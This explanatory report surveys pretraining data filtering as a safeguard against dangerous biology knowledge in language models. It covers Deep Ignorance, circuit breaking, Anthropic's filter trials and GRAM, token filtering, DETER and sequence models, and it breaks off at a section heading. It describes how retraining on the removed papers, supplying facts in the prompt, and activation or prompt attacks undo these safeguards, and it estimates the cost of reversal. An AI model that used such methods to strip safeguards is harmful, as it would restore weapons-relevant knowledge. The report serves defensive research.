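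Software searched 409,935,485 documents and set aside every one that contained two or more of the terms. Requiring two terms meant that a page was not set aside just for mentioning a virus once in passing. About 8.4% of the documents, or 35 million, still met the rule, partly because the list included broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

Most of these documents were probably harmless. The researchers had Llama classify about 75,000 web documents that the list had set aside, and it labelled only about 11% of them as dangerous. The share was similar in the first section's invented example, at 16%. But the list did catch nearly all the dangerous documents, including 98% of those in a labelled test set.

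The second stage was a classifier that read only the documents the list had set aside. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled examples. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the classifier might have missed the same facts in a lecture or a news story. To prevent this, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added the rewrites to the training set.

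O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless pages to missing dangerous ones, so they set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed a document if any part of it scored higher. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed less than half as much of the data used in the last phase of training.

The two stages together removed some unlikely documents, including a Wikipedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. The researchers acknowledged that their filters probably flagged many documents by mistake.

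The whole process added at most 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model. About half of that was for having Llama write the extra examples. The computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so the percentage should be smaller for a larger model.

### Replacing the removed documents

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of following instructions.

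The researchers compared a model trained on unfiltered data with models trained on two main versions of the filtered data. In both phases, the "strong filter" removed every document that the word list flagged. The "weak filter" did the same in the first phase, but in the second phase the classifier could restore flagged documents, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The researchers trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating some documents to make up for the ones they had removed. Without the repetition, a filtered model would have been trained on less text than an unfiltered one, and that alone might have lowered its score on the biology exam.

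Dangerous documents are mostly scientific, so replacing them with ordinary web pages would have reduced the amount of science in the training data. With the weak filter, the researchers instead filled the gap in the second phase with documents that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, so a lower exam score was more likely to come from losing the dangerous subjects than from training on less science in general.

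### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the main results. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA and HellaSwag test common sense about everyday situations, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 harder-to-guess questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
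| WMDP-Bio, completion test | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Guessing gives 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio. The filtered models scored about that on the completion test. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 and 10 points above chance. *Deep Ignorance*, a companion post from EleutherAI, reports that filtering brought WMDP-Bio scores close to random chance, which is true of the completion test but overstates the effect on the multiple-choice version.

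The leftover score may come from documents the filter missed, from general biology, or from shortcuts that the researchers didn't remove. For example, a question stayed in the exam if only two of the three models could guess it. Shortcuts clearly helped on the 405 questions that all three had guessed, where the weakly filtered model scored 57%.

The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the biology exam. The gap between them stayed at about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

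Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, while the weak filter, which kept more harmless science, barely lowered it. The weakly filtered model gained seven points on LAMBADA for no obvious reason, so another filter may not produce the same gain.

These tests are less informative about the fields closest to the filter's target. The researchers reported school and college biology separately and found little change, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that score because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they were removing. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory would want to know how much the model had lost in those subjects.

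The models were also weak for their time. The unfiltered one scored 43% on the harder-to-guess questions, while other open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 56% and 65%. The researchers stopped training once a model passed 50% on the full exam so they could use their remaining compute to test filters. As a result, their filter had less knowledge to keep out than a filter for a competitive model would.

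### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers the filter was built to remove. They trained on all 24,453 papers twice, which took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The exam's questions came from papers like these, so the retraining was well matched to the test.

The filtered models improved, but they still did noticeably worse on the exam than the unfiltered model. EleutherAI calls this tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness because it didn't expect the filter to withstand unlimited good data. It hoped the filter would stop people who had little data.

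The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains a model to change its activations for text on a forbidden subject. The aim is for the new activations to point at right angles to the old ones, so that the original information is no longer readable, while activations for harmless text stay the same. Before any retraining, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. After a small amount of retraining on the papers, the model's scores returned to the level of the unfiltered model. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining.

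Filtering also kept working after retraining on harmless text. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, since retraining on even unrelated text can uncover knowledge that a safeguard has hidden. The filtered models' scores on the biology exam didn't change, because the articles didn't contain the facts those models lacked.

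When the study came out, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstated the results, because the model's scores rose when the researchers retrained it on the missing subject, although it learned slowly.

### Teaching false biology

Besides keeping the model ignorant, the researchers tried teaching it things that were wrong. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the technical content with a jumble of school-level facts about cells. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the second phase of training.

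Training on the false papers made the models slightly slower to learn from later retraining, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but it was otherwise no better than filtering alone. It often raised their scores on the biology exam. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that the papers had taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better. They also thought that rewriting each paper separately had produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models had no consistent false account to learn.

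### Reading what the user supplies

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers on dangerous subjects. The models answered each question once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they relied on memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they had the abstract.

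Filtering offers no obvious protection when the model is given the information during use. Circuit breaking did better, because it disrupts the model's processing of a forbidden subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. Combining the safeguards also worked better than using either alone against several attacks that used prompts or altered the model's activations.

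But circuit breaking is the safeguard that retraining removes most easily. No safeguard or combination of safeguards held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the information. Two defences with different weaknesses protect less than they seem to if an attacker can exploit both weaknesses at once, as anyone who has downloaded the model can.

### Why biology differed from abuse

Training on only the safest text made Maini and colleagues' model comply with more harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' models to find out why filtering had worked better for biology. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to retraining than the unfiltered one, and considerably more vulnerable to one kind of prompt attack.

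They suggested that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, meaning general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A fact about how a particular virus mutates is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents probably won't guess it. But a model needs no special information to write an insult, because it can learn the words and the hostility from almost any text. It may also need bad examples to learn what to avoid.

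This fits the results so far, including the fact that LIMA, fine-tuned on almost entirely harmless examples, readily gave advice about drugging a dog. It is still a hypothesis, because the two experiments used different models, filters and measures of harm, and the models in the toxicity comparison had only 1.7 billion parameters. The distinction also doesn't cover everything people would like to filter, such as hacking, which depends on both facts about particular software and general programming skill.

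### Reversing the filter for under $100

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* through retraining would cost less than $100. They based this on the computing time that O'Brien and colleagues had reported for four retraining runs. One full run used nearly 10 hours on a high-end chip, which would cost about $50 at $5 an hour.

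The estimate is compatible with the claim of strong resistance because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues estimated what an attacker would pay. If undoing one safeguard costs $1 (an invented figure) and undoing another costs $50, the second is fifty times as resistant and still cheap to undo. The retraining used about 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training, so it cost a tiny fraction as much.

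The two papers differ on how much the retraining achieved. Maiwald and colleagues say it recovered the lost performance, but EleutherAI reported that the filtered models were still behind when it ended. Closing the gap might take more training, though probably not enough to deter anyone. In the peer-reviewed version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) conceded that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more.

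They hoped that the cost of data would make retraining difficult. Making the WMDP exams and datasets had cost more than $200,000, so they inferred that collecting good retraining material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect than harmless papers on related subjects. Maiwald and colleagues also note that their estimate assumes suitable data is already available. They add that some people currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

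How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. A person with no data and little expertise may fail, while a well-funded group could hire the experts. The barrier could also fall suddenly, because once someone had collected and shared a dataset, everyone else would pay only for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues noted that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

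### O'Brien's change of mind

By autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien had come to think that the paper's emphasis was too optimistic. He and his colleagues had written mostly as defenders showing what filtering could do, and he thought they should have written as attackers. In his view, the main message should have been that filtering prevents a model from learning a subject but isn't enough to make an open-weight model safe. He didn't withdraw any of the paper's results, and the paper had reported the main weaknesses.

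He also changed his mind about supplied information. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues had argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This was reasonable for a chatbot that mostly found and repeated facts, since someone who already had the right paper gained little from having a chatbot repeat it.

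An AI agent, which plans and carries out a long series of tasks, can add much more. O'Brien, for example, said that he knows how to program but still gets enormous help from Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. He values them for the work they do with information he already has or could easily find. If the same holds in biology, an agent that had never read about a dangerous subject could still greatly help someone who gave it the right documents.

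That makes it a more serious weakness than it seemed in 2025 that people can give a filtered model the missing information while using it. It also weakens the argument that data is the bottleneck, since a capable agent might help to find and organise the data. Neither version of *Deep Ignorance* tested agents. The models answered exam questions and hadn't been trained to hold a conversation.

O'Brien now worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. This is hard for outsiders to check. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that some developers said they filtered training data for safety, but none had described their methods, how much they removed or what difference it made. O'Brien thinks strict filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable. In his view, the lasting solution would stop an open-weight model, even after retraining, from learning a dangerous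 subject or reasoning about it when given the facts. Nobody knows how to do this yet, and he wants developers of open-weight models to invest heavily in finding out.

### The case for keeping the filter

Filtering remains worth doing even if O'Brien is right, because he objects to relying on it alone. Maiwald and colleagues, who produced the $100 estimate, also wrote that strict filtering was the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. It adds less than 1% to the cost of training, does little measurable harm to general knowledge, and survives the ordinary fine-tuning that accidentally breaks other defences. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) also reported encouraging results at Anthropic, which the next section describes.

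The case for filtering dangerous biology out of training data is stronger for a company that keeps its model's parameters private, since it controls retraining and can check the documents that users supply. If someone gets past those checks and the model's refusals, a filtered model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal.

Such a company could even use the model's ability to learn from a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues proposed keeping dual-use biology in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model would read the relevant papers when those users needed them, and everyone else would get a model that had never been trained on them. The company would have to decide whom to trust and keep the database secure, but it could withdraw a user's access at any time, which it can't do with knowledge in a model that people have already downloaded.

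## Weapons-related text at large developers, and whether filtering holds as models grow

Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private, so it should be well placed to benefit from filtering. In August 2025 it published encouraging results from a trial of a filter for weapons-related text, but by early 2026 an employee was explaining why the company had not relied on such a filter.

### Choosing a filter at Anthropic

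Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in order to remove it. The method that needed the least compute measured how often a document used names from a list of dangerous items. Another compared two language models, one of which had been trained on harmful documents. If that model predicted a new document much better than the ordinary one did, the document probably resembled the harmful ones. They also had a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge documents against written rules, and fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

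They had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude write some. The harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, the exam whose biology part O'Brien's team used for *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers then gave the classifiers an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that get flagged):

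F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model for that. They also tried supplementing it with the list of names and with a second step in which Sonnet judged documents.

To compare these filters, they trained pairs of language models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet made the filter useless, and the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one.

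Chen and colleagues suspected a distribution shift, because Sonnet's high score came from documents written by a language model, which differ from real training documents. They also thought a classifier might learn to recognise harm more easily from labelled examples than from written rules. Either way, a developer who trusted the F1 scores would have chosen the wrong classifier, and only the expensive test of training whole models revealed this.

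### What the 33% reduction means

Chen and colleagues reported that the best filter, the small model alone, cut harmful knowledge by 33%. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. The researchers counted only the score above the 25% that guessing would get:

share remaining = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = about 67%

The 33% reduction is therefore 2.9 points out of 8.7. On an exam of 1,000 questions, the filtered model would get 308 right instead of 337. Both accuracy figures have a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could be between about 25% and 41%.

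Subtracting the score for guessing is reasonable, because no filter can push a model's knowledge below zero. But it makes a small change look large when the model knew little to begin with. This model scored only 8.7 points above chance on four-option questions, so the trial is weak evidence of how much a filter would remove from a model that answers most of them correctly. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model started 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering removed about half of that margin.

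Filtering had small side effects. At the chosen threshold, the filtered model did no worse, within the margin of error, on ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose or code. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning or a prompt could restore the missing knowledge, and listed both as future work.

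### Why Anthropic relied on other safeguards

In a post on X in early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company decided against filtering chemical and biological weapons text from training data after looking into it. He acknowledged the appeal of a model that lacks dangerous knowledge.

Wei wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do. Removing more text had mixed results. He thought better results would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering what the tools returned, but this did not give it enough assurance.

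The company instead favoured Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. Wei said these were easier to adapt to new threats and tricks. He didn't rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers about how people monitor AI systems.

Wei's post and the 2025 trial may not conflict, because a drop of 2.9 points can fairly be called either a 33% reduction or a relatively small effect. But Wei gave no figures and did not say which experiments he meant. Parts of his case were also predictions, including the claim about how much science a successful filter would have to remove.

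His point about research tools leads to a stronger objection. Even if a filter worked perfectly, a developer whose model could search the web would still need a safeguard to stop it from finding and using dangerous information. If that safeguard worked, it would also stop the model from using dangerous information it already knew, so the filter would add nothing.

The objection depends on the other safeguard working every time. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a filter can make an imperfect safeguard more reliable. A model that has learned a dangerous procedure can give it in a short answer, but one trained on filtered data must look up information and reason at length, which gives a classifier much more text in which to detect the problem. This helps only when the model's output is monitored, and someone who steals the parameters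 can run the model without the classifier.

### The evidence O'Brien asked for

Kyle O'Brien replied to Wei some months before the change of mind described in the previous section. He was glad that Anthropic had shared its experience, but he thought that other developers needed more evidence before giving up on filtering. He wanted to know:

- how much dangerous ability the filter had removed, and how much harmless knowledge of related subjects had gone with it
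- whether the filter was a simple word list or had several stages
- whether Anthropic had tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning on safe material
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects
- whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts
- whether it had run all these experiments, or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

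The choice of replacement documents could matter a great deal. O'Brien said that in his own project, adding extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. Chen and colleagues kept the number of examples equal, but they don't report favouring biology when they replaced the filtered documents. If Anthropic's later work didn't favour it either, Wei may have overestimated how much harmless scientific knowledge filtering removes.

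Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's filtering. In 2025, the company released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Its model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), states that OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers. It did not describe its method, as O'Brien and colleagues noted, so outsiders cannot tell how much the filtering contributes to gpt-oss's safety.

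Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had the resources to filter well but kept their pretraining secret. She attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright concerns. A company could answer most of O'Brien's questions without publishing its data or its filter.

### One model for the public and another for biologists

O'Brien also suggested a way to keep filtering from hindering science. A developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two copies of it. One copy, for general use, would go through the usual later training and serve more than 99% of users, with perhaps as much knowledge of biology as a first-year doctoral student. The developer would train the other copy further on the removed documents and open it only to registered users, such as biologists.

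The proposal assumes that relatively few people need the dangerous knowledge and that most of the risk comes from everyone else. It would do little about a registered scientist with bad intentions. Unlike the earlier database proposal from O'Brien and colleagues, it would have the restricted model learn the material instead of looking it up. That should help with work that needs thorough knowledge of the subject, but a developer can't remove one paper from a trained model as easily as from a database.

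Cost is the main practical question. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one set of abilities, and describes training two separate frontier models as prohibitively expensive. O'Brien's proposal avoids most of that expense, since the two versions share their pretraining. Rathi and Radford likewise expect a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and that starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

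Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tested an alternative that needs only one model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, a method that adds a separate group of artificial neurons for each dangerous subject. Training on ordinary text changes the model's parameters as usual. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology neurons change. The developer can later delete those neurons, or keep them for trusted users.

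One experiment used four groups, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each can be on or off, so a single training run produces 2⁴ = 16 possible models. Anthropic reports that deleting a group worked about as well as never training on its subject, and that restoring the deleted knowledge by retraining was about as hard as restoring filtered knowledge. The results held at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between "on" and "off" widened as the models grew.

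These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and was unsure whether it ever would. It also warned that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any such method to separate them, which is close to Wei's objection to broad filters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, according to *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, one of the method's developers. A developer could delete the dangerous neurons before publishing the rest of the model.

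### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering loses some useful text because it throws away whole documents. Rathi and Radford measured this loss in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Many pages mostly about other subjects had a few medical sentences, and only about 23% of all pages had none.

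Such scraps can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that trained on English pages and still picked up some basic French from quotations in them. They therefore filtered individual tokens, which they labelled as follows:

1. Take an existing language model and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features that each respond to a particular topic or pattern. Have Claude describe the features and pick out the medical ones. This left 600.
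2. Label a token as medical if it activates at least two of those features far more strongly than usual (at least four standard deviations above the average).
3. Check the tokens next to it, and label them too if they activate even one of the features. Repeat until nothing changes. This catches all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
4. Train a small classifier on these labels and run it over the whole training set.

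The classifier reads the text in both directions because a word such as "virus" may have a medical or a computing meaning, depending on the words before and after it.

Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of leaving the labelled tokens out. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but trains only on predicting the others:

training loss = −(sum of log P(token, given the ones before it), over the non-medical tokens only)

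Token removal also replaced each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. Removal makes sentences harder to follow, but masking leaves the medical words visible as context, so the model can still learn something about them.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. They expressed the result as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

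For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both figures rose with model size.

These numbers can be converted to model sizes. Larger models in this experiment also trained on more text, so the computing grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and the token-filtered one about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 apparently comes from extending a trend line beyond the data. This leaves the exact size of token filtering's advantage over document filtering uncertain, though the advantage itself is clear.

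On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. When asked open questions about health, the token-filtered models were 10 to 20 times less likely to answer correctly (the paper gives both figures), and one attributed botulism to bullying and social media.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

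Such answers would be dangerous if a user believed them, so a developer would want the model to decline to answer. The experiments on toxic text suggested this might be difficult, because models trained on less abuse became worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford tested whether the same difficulty arose here by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

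The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary ones. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think a token-filtered model can tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are being used cruelly. In another test, which fits this explanation, small token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were much worse than unfiltered models at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only some of them.

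### Whether larger models escape the filter

The rising slowdown suggests that filtering also works on larger models, but there are two reasons to doubt that the trend will continue. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that larger models learn more from each example, so even a few missed documents could teach them a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford raise the same possibility and call it "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective after that. They also note that a capable model might learn what it needs from a few examples in a prompt or search result.

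Their own tests show that missed examples matter. When they deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removed more harmless text, which made the models somewhat worse at everything. Large models coped best with that loss.

The choice of medicine also limits how far the results apply to weapons. Removing an entire field resembles the broad filter that Wei thought would give up too much. He reported small effects from removing only the parts of biology and chemistry that deal with weapons, and the medical experiments didn't test a filter that narrow. A model that has lost only the most dangerous virology material can still reason from the rest of virology, while a model with no medicine has little to reason from.

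O'Brien wanted a proper study of how well filtering works as models grow, but said that his group and another, Geodesic Research, lacked the computing power for it. Rathi and Radford called for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, though even those would be small compared with commercial models.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether a developer could make a removed subject harder to learn later by also training the model to be bad at it.

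They first removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, up to 20% of its tokens. They then pretrained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents, in the opposite direction. In simplified form:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L(medical text)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the size of a step, and ∇L for the direction in which the model's prediction error, L, rises fastest. An ordinary step moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so the model predicts the text better, while a suppression step makes it predict the text worse. The number c, which was 5 for most of the models, makes the suppression steps larger.

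Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by fine-tuning each finished model on articles from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many tokens this took. They applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations for a chosen subject, to the document-filtered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
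|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, undoing DETER took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. General performance hardly changed. The model became somewhat worse at biology questions than with filtering alone, and its medical answers worsened far more.

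The column for document filtering is more worrying. The largest model had about nine times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about nine times as much text, yet it took slightly less retraining to undo the filter. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering leaves a larger gap in bigger models. A bigger model learns faster, so it can start further behind and still catch up quickly. In Rathi and Radford's own retraining tests, larger models also needed less retraining to recover, as a share of the original training.

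The two papers differ on how much token filtering helps. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took almost nine times as much retraining as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two in a model roughly half as large. The filtering rates and training methods differed, so it isn't clear which figure would apply to another developer.

All the amounts of retraining are small. Undoing document filtering in the largest model took 100,000 tokens, which a person reading nonstop would finish in under six hours. Undoing DETER took 2.09 million, or about five days of nonstop reading, and only 0.01% of what the model had originally trained on. Filtering appears far less durable here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models were still behind after 305 million tokens. The difference is probably partly due to how recovery was measured. A model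 can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer an exam question.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models directly on medical questions. The DETER model scored lower than the document-filtered model through the end of a longer round of retraining, but by then the token-filtered model scored just as low. Suppression might therefore add little to a good token filter on the measure that matters most. They suggest combining suppression with token filtering, but had not yet tried it.

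They also note that they trained each model only once, did not vary the quality of the classifier, and have no evidence about hazardous subjects or larger models. For the largest model, they lowered c to 3 and raised the share of tokens that token filtering removed, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

In one of their side experiments, the ordinary and suppression steps shared the running averages that training software keeps of past steps. The finished model then seemed to have far less medical knowledge, but a few steps of retraining removed nearly all of the difference. A developer who tested only the finished model would have chosen this version, which merely looked safer.

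### When large models learn best from unfiltered text

Every filter discards data, and developers of the largest models are running short of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied filters meant to improve quality, which remove spam, repetition and non-English pages. One widely used set of filters, RefinedWeb, kept 13% of the tokens in the paper's sample of web text, and another, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 2%.

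The researchers took 670 million tokens of raw web text, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for many passes. The smallest models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions.

They then added junk to the training data. Strings of random letters barely affected large models, and pages with shuffled words helped them. If a shuffled page contains "France", "Paris" and "capital", a model can still learn that these words are related.

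A simple mathematical model offers one explanation. Suppose the data contain ρ separate patterns, with strengths σ₁ to σ_ρ from strongest to weakest, and a model has room for only r of them. Then:

smallest possible error = σ²₍r+1₎ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

A small model can't fit every pattern, so junk can displace something useful. Once r reaches ρ, the model has room for all the patterns and the junk does no harm. The formula assumes that the patterns come from inputs that don't overlap, which is reasonable for random letters but not for dual-use biology.

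Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web collection would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, though they cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030. They expect filtering for quality to remain worthwhile until runs reach 10^30. They base the projection on samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

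These results are not evidence against filtering for safety. The researchers measured how well models predicted ordinary text and answered ordinary questions. By that standard, learning to make a nerve agent from a web page is no different from learning anything else. A safety filter is meant to make the model worse at something, so a test of the filter should measure how much else the model loses.

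The study suggests that this loss matters more as models grow, because large models can learn from text that small ones can't use. But safety filters usually remove much less than quality filters. *Deep Ignorance*'s weak filter removed 5% of the data in the last phase of training, while the medical filters removed about a fifth, which would be harder to replace.

Dropping the quality filters would also make safety filtering harder. Without RefinedWeb, the safety filter would have to search nearly eight times as much text. Much of that text would be in other languages or badly garbled, and a classifier trained on tidy English documents is likely to miss more of the dangerous pages in it. Large models that can learn from shuffled pages could presumably learn from some of the missed pages too.

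## Biological sequence models trained without viruses

The databases of genes and proteins used to train biological models usually record which organism each sequence came from, so developers can leave out viruses by removing the entries labelled as viral. Filtering web pages is harder, because developers first have to determine what each page is about.

But these models also depend more on data filtering. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers typically release them with open weights, so nobody can monitor what users do with them. The models also continue or complete sequences rather than answer requests, so refusal training is of little use.

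### What the models learn from sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. DNA needs only four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a genome model, learns by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. ESM-2, a family of protein models, learns by predicting hidden letters in protein sequences.

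This teaches a model some biology because evolution has already tried many of the alternatives. If a protein stops working when a certain amino acid changes, organisms with that change tend to die out, and the databases contain few of them. A trained model can therefore estimate how damaging a mutation is without seeing any laboratory results:

score = log P(new letter, given the rest) − log P(original letter, given the rest)

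A strongly negative score means that the model assigns the new letter a very low probability in that position, so the mutation is probably harmful. Researchers use these predictions to look for mutations that cause disease. Similar predictions for a virus might help someone identify mutations that would let it spread more easily or evade immunity.

Genome models can also write new sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a 2026 review by one of the model's developers, describes how researchers used the model to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They first fine-tuned it on thousands of related bacteriophage genomes. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 produced viruses that multiplied and stopped the target bacteria from growing. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the same success rate with viruses that infect people would be alarming.

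### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

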